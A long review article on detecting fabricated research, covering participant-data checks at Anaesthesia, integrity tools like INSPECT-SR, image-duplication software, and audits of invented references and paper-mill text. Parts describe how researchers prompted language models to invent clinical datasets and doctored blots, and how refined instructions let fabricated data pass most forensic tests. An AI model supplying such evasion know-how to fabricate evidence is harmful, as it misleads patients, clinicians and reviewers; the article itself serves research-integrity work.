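The 44% has two big weaknesses as an estimate of how common false data are. Carlisle was the only assessor, so we don't know how often another expert would have agreed. He also knew who the authors were and where they worked, and was openly less inclined to believe a trial if the same authors had previously submitted a zombie. He could not rule out that he had magnified a bias against submissions from China and Egypt. He must also have missed some false data, because he sometimes found more on a second or third look.

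The other weakness is that he did not request the data at random. Until March 2019, he asked only when he was suspicious, which was in 16 of 314 trials. After that, the journal routinely asked authors from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Suspicion alone can't explain the result, because more than 40% of the spreadsheets still contained false data after the requests became routine. His table also lists 29 spreadsheets from other countries in this later period. Twelve had false data, a similar share, but only one was a zombie, compared with 34 of the 108 from the seven countries. So the high rate of false data seems fairly general, but the choice of countries may have raised the rate of zombies.

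Carlisle thinks that his findings apply to most journals and that editors should plan as though one submission in four were fatally flawed. If we accept his judgements, the safe minimum for *Anaesthesia* is 8%. That figure assumes he missed no flawed trials among the 373 without spreadsheets, and he almost certainly missed some. The comparison between trials with and without spreadsheets is more reliable than either percentage. In a statistical model that also included the date of submission and the baseline p-value, having the participant data multiplied the odds of finding false data by 47 (plausible range 17 to 144).

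Rejecting a trial did not always keep it out of the literature. Authors later published about a third of the trials with false data, nearly all in other journals. Confidentiality rules prevented *Anaesthesia* from warning other editors in advance.

### An ivermectin trial with repeated blocks

During the pandemic, several systematic reviews (studies that combine all the trials on a question) concluded that ivermectin, a drug against parasites, reduced deaths from covid-19. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2024) recount in *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* that these reviews had unknowingly included trials that appear to be partly or wholly fabricated. The spreadsheet for one of these trials contained repeating blocks of data.

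A repeated block of patients is much stronger evidence of copying than a single repeated patient. Suppose a trial has 400 patients, and any two of them have a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching in every column. There are about 80,000 possible pairs, so one matching pair would not be surprising. But the chance that ten consecutive patients match another ten, in the same order, is 1 in 10⁵⁰ for any two given positions in the file. That rules out coincidence, so a checker only needs to decide between deliberate copying and a clerical accident. If someone pasted part of the file twice by mistake, the patient numbers and dates should repeat too. If only the medical data repeat, somebody has probably edited the copy.

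GRIM and statcheck would most likely have missed the copied patients, because statistics calculated from copied records are still arithmetically consistent. The copies also have realistic ages and weights if the originals did, so the baseline table may look normal.

The clear benefit of ivermectin disappeared when reviewers excluded the suspect trials. Mo and colleagues describe how Cochrane reviewers screened trials of the drug for integrity before assessing their methods. In the first update of their review, the reviewers excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials and found no clear effect on deaths.

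### Getting the data, and what to do without them

Authors usually send participant data if a journal asks before publication, as 87% did in Bramley's survey. Of the nine groups that sent none, one cited ethical concerns and another wanted the journal to accept the paper first. But fabricators can send data too, and all 67 trials in which Carlisle found false data by examining participant data came from authors who had complied.

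Someone then has to examine the files, which took Carlisle hours for some spreadsheets and more than 24 hours for one zombie trial that his journal had already published. Outward signs are a weak guide to which trials deserve this effort. *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, by Bramley and two co-authors, found that the problematic trials at *Anaesthesia* had each taken place at a single hospital or clinic and tended to have fewer authors, but that nothing else reliably distinguished them from the rest.

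Checklists are mainly for people who review published trials, who rarely get the data. The TRACT checklist has 19 questions about the trial and its authors. Its warning signs include a team of three or fewer authors and dropouts that leave exactly fifty patients in each group. When Mol and colleagues tested a draft, users who assessed the same papers agreed on 65% of the answers. The draft allowed only "yes" or "no", so two people answering by coin toss would have agreed on 50%. Users disagreed most about whether a treatment effect was implausibly large, often because they didn't know the field.

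INSPECT-SR is a newer tool for systematic reviewers. Wilkinson and colleagues began with 102 possible checks and set aside 33 for a separate tool because they required participant data. The finished version has 21 checks, and Mo and colleagues report that Cochrane backs it. According to the protocol, INSPECT-SR is not a diagnostic test for fraud, because no definitive test exists to compare it with.

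Checklists for screening trials can have large effects on reviews and guidelines. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* cites a team that applied a screening tool to 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews and judged that 95 of them should be excluded, which changed the conclusions or implications of six reviews. An international guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome excluded 45% of the eligible trials. Nobody knows how many of the excluded trials were genuine. Late registration, for example, is as much a sign of disorganised researchers as of dishonest ones. A review that leaves out honest trials loses evidence, though it may still be more reliable than one that includes fabricated trials.

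### Training software to recognise fakes

All these checks look for patterns that somebody thought of in advance. In *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, Bradshaw and Payne (2021) instead trained machine-learning models on examples. They took measurements of 17,156 genes from 100 real tumour samples and added 50 fake samples. They made the fakes in three ways: picking random numbers within each gene's observed range, drawing each value from the real values for that gene, or starting from a real sample and having software gradually replace every value with a prediction. Five types of model trained on half the samples and then classified the other half as real or fake.

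Two-thirds of the samples were real, so a model that called everything real would be right 67% of the time. The models were 72% to 98% accurate on fakes made of random numbers, but only 58% to 74% accurate on fakes built from real values, where one model called every sample real. Surprisingly, the most sophisticated fakes, which preserved the relationships between genes, were the easiest to detect. Four of the five models classified them all correctly, so data that looks realistic to a biologist may still be easy for software to identify as fake.

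Bradshaw and Payne then replaced the 17,156 measurements with 20 numbers, the frequencies of each digit in the first two decimal places. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 100%, and the same model could now be applied to datasets of any size. But the models were trained on real samples from the same study and fakes made by the same method. An editor who receives an unfamiliar dataset has neither, so these figures probably overstate how well the approach would work at a journal.

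### Patients invented by a language model

In 2023, the eye surgeons Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to invent data for a trial comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. The data favoured one operation, although a real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both up to two years after surgery. Giannaccare said the model could produce such data in minutes, the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reported.

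Jack Wilkinson, who leads the INSPECT-SR project, and Zewen Lu examined the dataset at *Nature*'s request. Many patients had first names that did not fit their recorded sex. Patients' vision measurements before and after surgery did not correlate with each other, and vision did not correlate with the results of an eye-imaging test. Wilkinson still thought it was quite easy to create data that are at least superficially plausible.

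Matthias Wjst obtained the same file from its creators and was less impressed. In *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, a post on his blog Science Surf, he lists seven flaws he found with a quick script. No values were missing, which hardly ever happens in a real clinic. Surgeons had supposedly performed planned operations at weekends, an unusual number of patients were 17 years old, and the second and third digits of some measurements were unevenly distributed. But he did not expect a high correlation between vision before and after surgery, so the experts disagreed about one of the signs of fabrication. They also all knew that the data were fake, which makes flaws easier to find and leaves open how many they would have found in a genuine file.

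Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, had GPT-4o invent 6,166 surgical patients and compared them with the same number of real patients from a hospital in Seoul. Given only a description of the variables, the model made half of the patients diabetic, compared with 10% of the real ones. When the prompt included the real averages and proportions, 12 of the 13 variables matched, though one of these was just the case number. The exception was body mass index, which the model had calculated from height and weight. Its average was slightly too high, as you would expect if the model had drawn heights and weights separately, without making taller patients heavier.

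Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation*, found the same weakness in newer models. They gave three models the summary statistics of 1,000 Japanese patients with hip fractures and asked each to invent 1,000 more. Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced the averages and standard deviations almost perfectly. But the summary statistics did not show how the variables were related, and the models often got these relationships wrong. In the real data, patients who stayed in hospital longer received more rehabilitation, with a correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.84 in Gemini's data, 0.41 in GPT-5.6 Sol's and 0.02 in Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Claude's data also included 24 patients with more rehabilitation than Japanese payment rules allow in the time available.

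Checking correlations is therefore promising if the checker has comparable real data. In the hip-fracture study, even the best match was only approximate, and a checker without data from real patients would have had trouble objecting to Gemini's 0.84. Each model had only one attempt, and nobody had told it to avoid detection. A fabricator could ask for particular correlations or try again until the data looked right.

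Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), now including Wjst, tested what happens when the fabricator knows the checks in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*. They had GPT-4o create 12 datasets for fictional eye studies and ran 304 forensic tests on them. Of these, 103 (34%) found signs of fabrication, mostly familiar ones such as mismatched names, weekend visits, wrongly calculated ages and very weak correlations. The team then added these lessons to the instructions for a customised version of the model and used it to produce 12 more datasets. Only 14 of the 304 tests (4.6%) on the new datasets found anything, and four datasets passed as authentic. If the tests had all used the usual 5% significance threshold, genuine data would have failed about as often.

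The other eight refined datasets still had detectable flaws, such as suspiciously shaped distributions, so the checks still had some use. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and instructions written by a few eye doctors were enough to remove most of the signs of fabrication. A better prompt cannot, however, supply the records that Wjst, in his blog post, said a commission would find missing if it investigated the 2023 trial: a registry entry, written procedures and a backup of the data.

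## Can software spot faked images better than people can?

Copied rows exposed false data in many of the spreadsheets that Carlisle examined, and copied pictures expose faked laboratory experiments in a similar way. In biology, a photograph is often the main evidence for a result. Photographs of two different specimens never match exactly, because each has its own specks, smudges and random noise. If a paper shows the same photograph twice, once as a healthy rat's liver and once as a poisoned rat's, at least one of the labels must be false.

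Much of the research on faked images concerns western blots, which show how much of a particular protein a sample contains. As Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *GAN-Blot*, a researcher separates the sample's proteins by weight, transfers them to a membrane, and uses antibodies to make the particular protein visible as a horizontal band. This often takes several days, whereas anyone with image-editing software can copy a band in a minute or two.

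*The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) gives the classic estimate of how common duplicated images are. Bik and colleagues looked through 20,621 papers that mentioned western blots, published between 1995 and 2014, and found inappropriate duplications in 782 of them (3.8%). In 230 of these papers, the same image appeared twice unchanged, which can easily happen by accident when someone assembles a figure. In 356, someone had shifted, rotated or flipped one of the copies. In the other 196, someone had altered the image itself, for instance by copying one group of cells to several places in it. Moving or altering an image takes some effort, so Bik and colleagues thought misconduct was more likely in those papers, though they could not establish anyone's intent.

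They did all this by eye, so people can find duplicated images if they look for them. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspected manuscripts for manipulated images before publication, had a duplication rate of 0.3%, compared with 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*.

### One journal, checked by eye and then by software

Sholto David, a volunteer who looks for image problems in published papers, tested how much software adds to a careful human search. For his preprint *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* (2023), he went through all 1,540 articles the journal had published since 2014 and found 715 research papers with relevant images. He checked these by eye, then ran them through Imagetwin, a commercial program that looks for duplicated images within a paper and across a large database of published ones.

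Inappropriate duplications appeared in 115 papers (16%). David found 74 of them by eye, and Imagetwin led him to the other 41, so an experienced person looking for duplications missed more than a third of the known cases. Some were very hard to see. In a study of ginseng in rats, the software picked out small areas of tissue that somebody had cloned within the image.

The journal's reviewers and editors had approved all 115 papers. David (2023), in *Lashing out at Toxicology Reports*, points out that he found most of them in his spare time, before he had an Imagetwin account, so the lack of specialist software is a poor excuse. When he publicly questioned one rotated and overlapping image, an author replied that it came from a different rat and that he could confirm this "by measuring the diameter".

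Because David always searched first, his study measures what Imagetwin adds to a person's search, not how well it would work alone. He decided by himself whether each match was a real problem. Martyn Rittman and Allie Tatarian, who reviewed the preprint, wanted at least one more person to check the matches and more discussion of false positives. The 16% is also not typical of journals, since David chose one with a troubled reputation.

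Evanko's *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* reports a small test by the American Association for Cancer Research of how much time software saves. Five editors checked 27 manuscripts by hand and then again with Proofig, a similar program. By hand, they took 8 minutes per manuscript and found 5 duplications. With Proofig, they took 4.4 minutes, including the time to examine its matches, and found 11. The editors already knew the manuscripts by the second round, which probably made the software look faster than it is. A second look may also have helped them find more duplications, but it is unlikely to explain why they found more than twice as many.

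The same journals used Proofig on 1,367 manuscripts that they were about to accept, and editors queried duplications in 207 of them. Only 12 of those contained no duplication. Authors said that 63% of the cases were accidents and that another 28% were deliberate reuse for presentation. In five cases, they had no explanation or were still investigating, and the journals did not proceed with those manuscripts. Authors have a motive to call a duplication an accident, so the 63% may be too high. Still, Proofig is good at finding duplicated images, and most duplicated images are probably not fabrications.

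### Copies in other people's papers

Software has its biggest advantage over human reviewers in spotting images that have already appeared in someone else's paper. A reviewer can compare the images within one paper, but reuse across papers is much harder to notice.

*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) began as a review of treatments for brain injury after subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke. Hundreds of compounds had supposedly worked in animals, but none worked in patients. This seemed implausible, so the team abandoned the review and examined the papers' images instead. They first checked a random sample of 80 papers by eye, but this took so much work that they used Imagetwin software to check all 608.

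Comparing 608 papers with each other means checking nearly 185,000 pairs, and Imagetwin also compared them with a database that grew to about 75 million images during the project. Matching software typically converts small patches of each image into short numerical descriptions, which stay roughly the same if someone rotates or brightens the picture. The program can then search for similar descriptions instead of comparing every pixel of every image.

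The team judged that 243 of the 608 papers (40%) were problematic, nearly all because of their images. In 133 papers, images overlapped with those in other papers, and in 102, images overlapped within a single figure. According to Retraction Watch's *Widespread image reuse, manipulation uncovered in animal studies of brain injury* (2025), the same images also appeared under different labels in studies of Alzheimer's disease, epilepsy and lung cancer. One picture presented as blood vessels in a human brain also appeared in an animal study. A reviewer of a stroke paper has almost no chance of recognising a picture from a lung cancer paper.

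The 40% figure applies to a field that already looked suspicious. Aquarius and colleagues describe the papers as potential misconduct that needs investigation, though they argue that honest mistakes are unlikely to explain so many cases at so many institutions.

Imagetwin also missed duplications the team could see. It can give different results for a whole PDF and for a single high-resolution image from the same paper. It can only match images that are in its database, and David suspects it misses images stolen from paywalled papers. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, warns its researchers in *What is Imagetwin?* that the program misses a notable share of problems even in microscope images and blots, and is unlikely to find any in graphs. For now, a person using the software will find more than either would alone.

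The American Society for Microbiology combines software with human checks at its 15 journals. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-year trial on 2,627 accepted manuscripts. A specialist looked at each match the software found, then used Photoshop to subtract one image from the other, which leaves a completely black image if the two are identical. Staff confirmed duplications in 248 manuscripts, and the journals revoked six acceptances because authors could not explain an image problem or produce the original data.

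Chaturvedi and colleagues report a duplication rate of 3.9% and conclude that it has not risen since the 2016 study. But they divided the 248 manuscripts with duplications by all 6,416 that the journals had accepted, including those never screened with Imagetwin. Bik and her co-authors counted only papers that mentioned western blots, so the fairer comparison is with the screened manuscripts, 9.4% of which had duplications. Better detection could explain much or all of the difference from the 2016 rate.

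Only about 5% of the duplications at the microbiology journals involved images from earlier publications, compared with more than half of the problematic papers on brain injury. Ordinary authors seem mostly to mix up their own files. Widespread copying between unrelated papers is harder to explain as an honest mistake, and it is also the kind of duplication people are worst at noticing.

### Testing language models on doctored images

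A general-purpose language model that accepts images could in principle do more than specialised programs such as Imagetwin and Proofig, for example by detecting that a picture contradicts its caption. In *THEMIS*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 such models with 4,054 questions about manipulated scientific images. They took 152 questions from real retraction cases, which they found by screening 1,432 retracted papers. For the rest, they made forgeries by splicing images together, copying objects within an image, generating images with AI, reusing images in altered form or changing the text so that it no longer matched the picture.

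GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 56.15%. This score is an index that averages results across tasks and deducts points for uneven performance, not the share of questions answered correctly, and it covers only the artificial forgeries. GPT-5 recognised 73% of the images with copied objects, but only 44% of the AI-generated ones. It was also bad at locating the altered part of an image.

In the duplication task, the model received two images and had to identify how one had been altered to produce the other. GPT-5's score fell from 38% with one alteration to 17% with three. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which required the model to name every alteration. For example, a model lost points if it identified a rotated copy but missed that the copy had also been flipped and resized. However, Ma and colleagues report that models often failed to detect the duplication at all.

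On the real cases, GPT-5 scored 23% for duplication, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model built for speed, scored 50%. GPT-5 identified the type of forgery in 44% of the other real cases, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, did so in 50%. So the overall ranking is a poor guide to which model would help an editor most.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The main results compare the models only with each other, so they do not show whether a model or a person is better at spotting faked images. They do show that in 2025 a journal could not rely on a leading language model to find forgeries in its figures.

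### Images with no original

Software that looks for duplicated images can catch a fake only if a second copy exists. An image generator can produce a blot that has no copy, so for such images checkers need a different kind of program, which estimates from the image itself whether AI produced it.

Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested three free detectors on 48 blots that he made with ChatGPT in May 2024 and 48 real ones from papers published in 2015. The best detector, Is It AI?, caught 96% of the fakes but also flagged 46% of the real blots, which would make it useless for routine screening. Hive Moderation caught only 19% of the fakes. Cropping the images from four columns of bands to two reduced the share of fakes that Is It AI? caught from 96% to 58%, so a fabricator could often evade it by showing less of the blot.

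ChatGPT's image generator has improved a lot since then. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, used a version from April 2026 to reverse the results of real experiments. They took 52 published images, either western blots or photographs of tumours grown in animals, and asked ChatGPT in plain English to change each one, for example by keeping the background and reversing the trend in the protein. This usually took five to ten attempts, and they kept only the successful ones.

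Twenty-four researchers with PhDs, all active peer reviewers who knew these types of image, viewed the 52 fakes and the 52 originals. They were right 50.5% of the time, no better than chance, and flagged the same share of fakes as of genuine images, 38.5%.

Of the three commercial detectors in the study, AI or Not did best, with an AUC of 0.79. This means it had a 79% chance of scoring a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine image. Is It AI? scored 0.73, and Illuminarty scored 0.49, about the same as guessing (0.5). Software beat the experts here, but not by enough for an editor to rely on it.

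Gosselin had also tested Is It AI?, which had an AUC of 0.90 on his older fakes. The drop to 0.73 is only weak evidence for the common worry that image generators are improving faster than detectors, because the two studies used different images and the company may have changed its detector in between.

The 2026 study's design probably made the fakes look harder to catch than they would be in practice. Luo, Tang and colleagues discarded the failed forgeries, gave the researchers no training, and chose detectors designed for everyday pictures instead of scientific ones. They also altered real images instead of inventing new ones, which is falsification rather than fabrication. Every fake therefore had a published original with a similar background. A program like Imagetwin might have found some of these originals, but nobody tried this.

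Two other studies used images that AI had generated from scratch. For *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used image generators from Google and OpenAI to produce about 150,000 scientific figures, mostly modelled on figures of experimental results. They tested nine existing detectors, which caught between 0.2% and 15% of the fakes. One detector classified every real figure correctly but caught only 1% of the fakes, because it labelled almost everything real. The figures were full of text and symbols, unlike the faces and landscapes that most detectors are trained on.

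Training a detector on scientific figures helped only against the generator whose fakes it had learned from. After training on fakes from Google's generator, it recognised 98% of that generator's fakes but only 28% of those from OpenAI's. Bradshaw and Payne's models for gene data had the same weakness. This is a problem for editors because they usually don't know which generator a fabricator used.

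Shao and colleagues built a generator specifically for western blots. The user draws the shape and position of the bands to show any result they want, and supplies a real blot whose background the program imitates. The team made more than 46,000 fake blots this way. Experts could not reliably tell them from real ones, and neither could existing detectors or the screening platforms publishers use. Real blots often have faint bands, blurred edges and smooth backgrounds, which people may mistake for signs of AI.

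Companies that sell detectors report much better results. Proofig's *AI-Generated Image Detection* gives a sensitivity of 95% for microscope images, with fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 real images. These figures could be accurate for the images the company tested but a poor indication of how well the product detects images from a new generator. Until someone independent tests it on fakes its developers have never seen, the figures from Shao and colleagues and Hu and colleagues seem a safer guide to how well detectors handle unfamiliar fakes.

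Elisabeth Bik, who led the 2016 study, now uses Imagetwin and Proofig. In Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026), she calls them very helpful for scanning large numbers of papers, though she and other volunteers still check papers by eye. But she describes their ability to recognise AI images as "not currently very reliable". They miss some AI images and flag low-contrast pictures from older papers that are probably genuine. Journals also compress images heavily before publication, which removes much of the fine detail that a detector could use.

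Even a perfect AI detector would not reliably detect fabrication. Jinjin Gu, a computer scientist at the research institute INSAIT, told Times Higher Education that a researcher might take a real photograph and then use AI to remove noise or sharpen it. An author may also openly use AI to draw a diagram, and someone can falsify a photograph with ordinary editing software, without AI.

### Asking for the original files

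Software is now clearly better than people at finding copied images, especially when the copies are in different papers. Neither people nor the detectors tested so far can reliably recognise a good AI-generated image. Both also miss some much simpler tricks. For example, a researcher can photograph two separate areas of one tissue slide and present them as coming from two different animals. Both images are real and neither is a copy, but the labels are false. Aquarius and colleagues note that nobody can detect this if the photographs don't overlap.

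Luo, Tang and colleagues propose that journals require the original, uncropped images at submission, such as the full membrane of a western blot and photographs with a time stamp. Staff would check the metadata, the information a camera or instrument stores in a file, and ask questions if somebody had removed it. Reviewers would look for biological impossibilities, such as a protein at the wrong weight or a tumour that grew too fast, instead of trying to spot traces of AI. Gu also favours establishing where an image came from over running the final version through a detector.

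Asking for original image files would help for the same reason that asking for spreadsheets helped at *Anaesthesia*. A fabricator would have to produce a whole set of consistent files instead of one convincing picture, and some would have nothing to send. The six revoked acceptances at the microbiology journals show that editors can act on missing originals without first proving that an image is fake. Asking early also saves staff time. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that resolving a concern about a figure took staff about 1.5 hours before publication and up to 10 hours afterwards.

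But original files are not proof either. People can edit metadata, and if a generator can make a convincing strip of bands, they can presumably train it to make a whole membrane. The files would be much stronger evidence if the microscope or scanner sent them straight to an archive that the researcher could not change. Even then, someone could image the same slide twice and label the images as coming from two different animals.

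## What does screening millions of papers find, and how many alarms are false?

Spreadsheets and original images are good evidence, but nobody could request and examine them for the whole scientific literature. Software that needs only the published text can search millions of papers for references to works that don't exist, or for wording that resembles known fakes. Both are indirect signs of fabrication, so it matters a lot how often the software flags papers with nothing wrong with them.

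### An audit of 97 million references

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* that checked biomedical papers for invented references. Their software scanned 2,471,758 papers containing 125.6 million references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). The papers came from the open-access part of the PubMed Central archive and appeared between January 2023 and February 2026.

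CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the software looked for fabricated references. For each reference with a PubMed identifier, a number that points to a single record, the software retrieved the record from the catalogues PubMed and Crossref. It compared the title and other details in the record with those the citing paper gave. Filters then removed mismatches with harmless explanations, such as an abbreviated title. The software searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as an ordinary error if the search found the work under another identifier, and as fabricated if it found nothing.

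About 97.1 million references had an identifier. The audit classed 4,046 of them, or about one in 24,000, as fabricated. These appeared in 2,810 papers. The rate rose steeply over the three years.

| | 2023 | 2025 | First seven weeks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | about 4 | 51.3 (end of year) | 56.9 |

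The graph in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) shows that the twelvefold rise in the headlines is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold. Even in early 2026, the audit found no fabricated references in more than 99.6% of papers.

The system's precision was 91%, so some 360 of the 4,046 references may be real works that it failed to find. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). The team didn't estimate the audit's sensitivity, as Practical Neurology points out, and it is probably low. The team left out the 23% of references that had no identifier, and these may include most of the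 fakes, because an invented paper has no identifier of its own. The fakes it caught carried the identifier of a different paper.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger estimate. The team searched for the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and three archives of preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), whether or not the references had identifiers. Some genuine references fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team measured how many failed before language models became popular and treated any later increase as invented references. By August 2025, the increase was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central. Topaz's figures for the end of that year give about 0.013% of the references checked, roughly one-twentieth of that rate.

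Topaz's count is almost certainly too low. Zhao and colleagues think theirs is too, because they accepted any reference with a real title even if the other details were wrong. But their method can't establish that any particular reference is invented, and it would count titles that went unmatched for any other reason that became more common after 2022.

Human reviewers rarely stop invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with the published versions, and found that 85% of the invented references were still there. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references that the company GPTZero found by scanning 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They were in 53 papers, each of which had been read by three to five expert reviewers.

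A journal can check references itself with free software, but it will get many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five programs on 104 references that they had checked by hand. Of these, 71 were genuine and 33 had problems, including wrong authors, broken links and works that didn't exist.

| Program | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
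|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but at its false-alarm rate it would flag about 20 of the 40 references in an honest paper. The test used only three documents, so the ranking could easily change with others. The programs often misread references when extracting them from a PDF, and no database lists every publication. Topaz's team avoided much of this trouble by using references that the archive had already put into a structured format and by adding filters.

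### What an invented reference proves

Once software has flagged a reference, a person can usually check within a few minutes whether the cited work exists. The check requires no data from the author, no statistics and no knowledge of the field. If the software is wrong, the author can send a copy of the cited work. Very few other signs of fabrication are this easy to confirm or refute.

Invented references may become harder to detect, because those from published papers now have entries in Google Scholar, and Zhao and colleagues found that the number of such entries is growing. Their procedure accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so it would miss an invented reference cited that often.

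But an invented reference is poor evidence about whether the data are real. A surgeon could honestly report results from forty real patients and still cite fake references that a chatbot supplied for the introduction. Of the 2,810 papers in Topaz's audit, 2,564 (91%) had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of these were likely honest mistakes. Someone who invents a whole trial can also easily give it an accurate reference list.

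Some cases are more worrying. In one surgical paper, 18 of 30 references were fabricated, each tailored to the paper's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists. CIDRAP also describes two authors who published 11 papers together in one surgical journal in a single year, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria. Topaz and colleagues considered this pattern consistent with a paper mill, a business that produces fake papers and sells authorship to researchers who need publications.

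References matter most in review articles, where the cited studies are the evidence. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik argue in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that an invented reference can be misconduct under American rules when it functions as data. In Topaz's audit, reviews had 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles did.

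Journals haven't settled what to do about these papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, want every paper with an invented reference retracted, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Resnik and Topaz think retraction should depend on how much the paper relies on the reference. Their view seems better if the aim is to remove false results, since an invented reference in an introduction doesn't affect the measurements. Still, pasting in references without looking them up is careless at best, and an investigator might reasonably call it reckless. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

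### Cancer papers that resemble the output of paper mills

Paper mills write so many papers that they probably reuse templates, changing the gene or the type of tumour each time. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise these templates from titles and abstracts.

The researchers started with 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database attributes to paper mills, and 2,202 papers they presumed to be genuine. They trained BERT, a small language model, to classify individual sentences from the two groups, and scored each paper by averaging the results for its sentences. They tested the model on 551 papers held out of training, then on a larger set of 3,094 papers in which volunteers had found manipulated images, plus 3,100 papers presumed genuine.

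The model flagged 87% of the suspected paper-mill papers in both tests. It also flagged 12 of the 275 presumed genuine papers in the smaller test (4.4%) and 27 of the 3,100 in the larger one (0.9%).

Scancar and colleagues then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024, and it flagged 261,245 (9.9%). The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In 2022, the share was over 10% even among the most-cited tenth of journals.

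Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 30% of these flags are false if one cancer paper in ten comes from a paper mill. But the number depends heavily on which test we rely on. If the model flags 4.4% of genuine papers, as in the smaller test, about 108,000 of the 261,245 flags are false. If it flags 0.9%, only about 21,000 are.

Even that range may be too narrow, because the presumed genuine papers weren't typical cancer papers. To keep undetected fakes out, the team chose papers from four prestigious journals, papers from Sweden, Finland and Norway and, for the training set, highly cited papers from Taiwan. Only 101 of the 2,202 presumed genuine papers in the training set came from institutions in mainland China, all of them in the prestigious journals. Honest but unremarkable papers from Chinese hospitals were therefore almost absent from both training and testing, and we don't know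 how often the model flags them. It flagged 36% of all the cancer papers from China, compared with 2% of those from the United States.

Scancar and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but are somewhat reassured by the suspected paper-mill papers that the model missed. Of these, 90% came from China, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests, so the model doesn't seem to flag Chinese papers indiscriminately. However, half the papers in the tests were presumed genuine and few of those were Chinese, so around 90% of the suspected paper-mill papers must have been Chinese. The model therefore missed Chinese papers roughly in proportion to their share of the suspected ones, and the comparison doesn't show how it treats genuine Chinese papers.

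A more persuasive test used 873 cancer papers in which other researchers had found faulty genetic sequences or misidentified cell lines, errors that are common in paper-mill products. The model flagged 72% of these papers, although it had no information about the errors. But the errors also occur in genuine research, so this test doesn't measure the false positive rate either.

A paper can resemble a paper-mill product for innocent reasons. Paper mills copy the style of real papers, and may have copied the flagged paper itself. Honest researchers writing in a second language may take stock phrases from published articles, some of which came from paper mills. BERT's output doesn't include reasons for its classifications, so an editor can't check whether a high score came from a suspicious template or from ordinary phrases in a popular field.

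### Wording and reputation

Scancar and colleagues gave their model a fairly easy comparison, since the two groups of papers differed in journal and country as well as honesty. Markowitz (2026), in *Retractions Revisited*, made a harder comparison. Two language models read 16,663 retraction notices and picked out those that mentioned fabrication, falsification or other misconduct, and a third model decided the cases where the first two differed. Markowitz then paired 800 of the papers identified as fraudulent with 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years, nearly all on the same topics.

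The study tested whether fraudulent scientists write more obscurely, perhaps to make their claims harder to check. Markowitz measured obscurity with five features: more jargon, more abstract language, more causal words such as "because", fewer positive words and lower readability. The fraudulent papers scored slightly higher overall. In a random pair of one fraudulent and one genuine paper, the fraudulent one would be more obscure about 58% of the time. Contrary to the theory, the fraudulent papers were easier to read.

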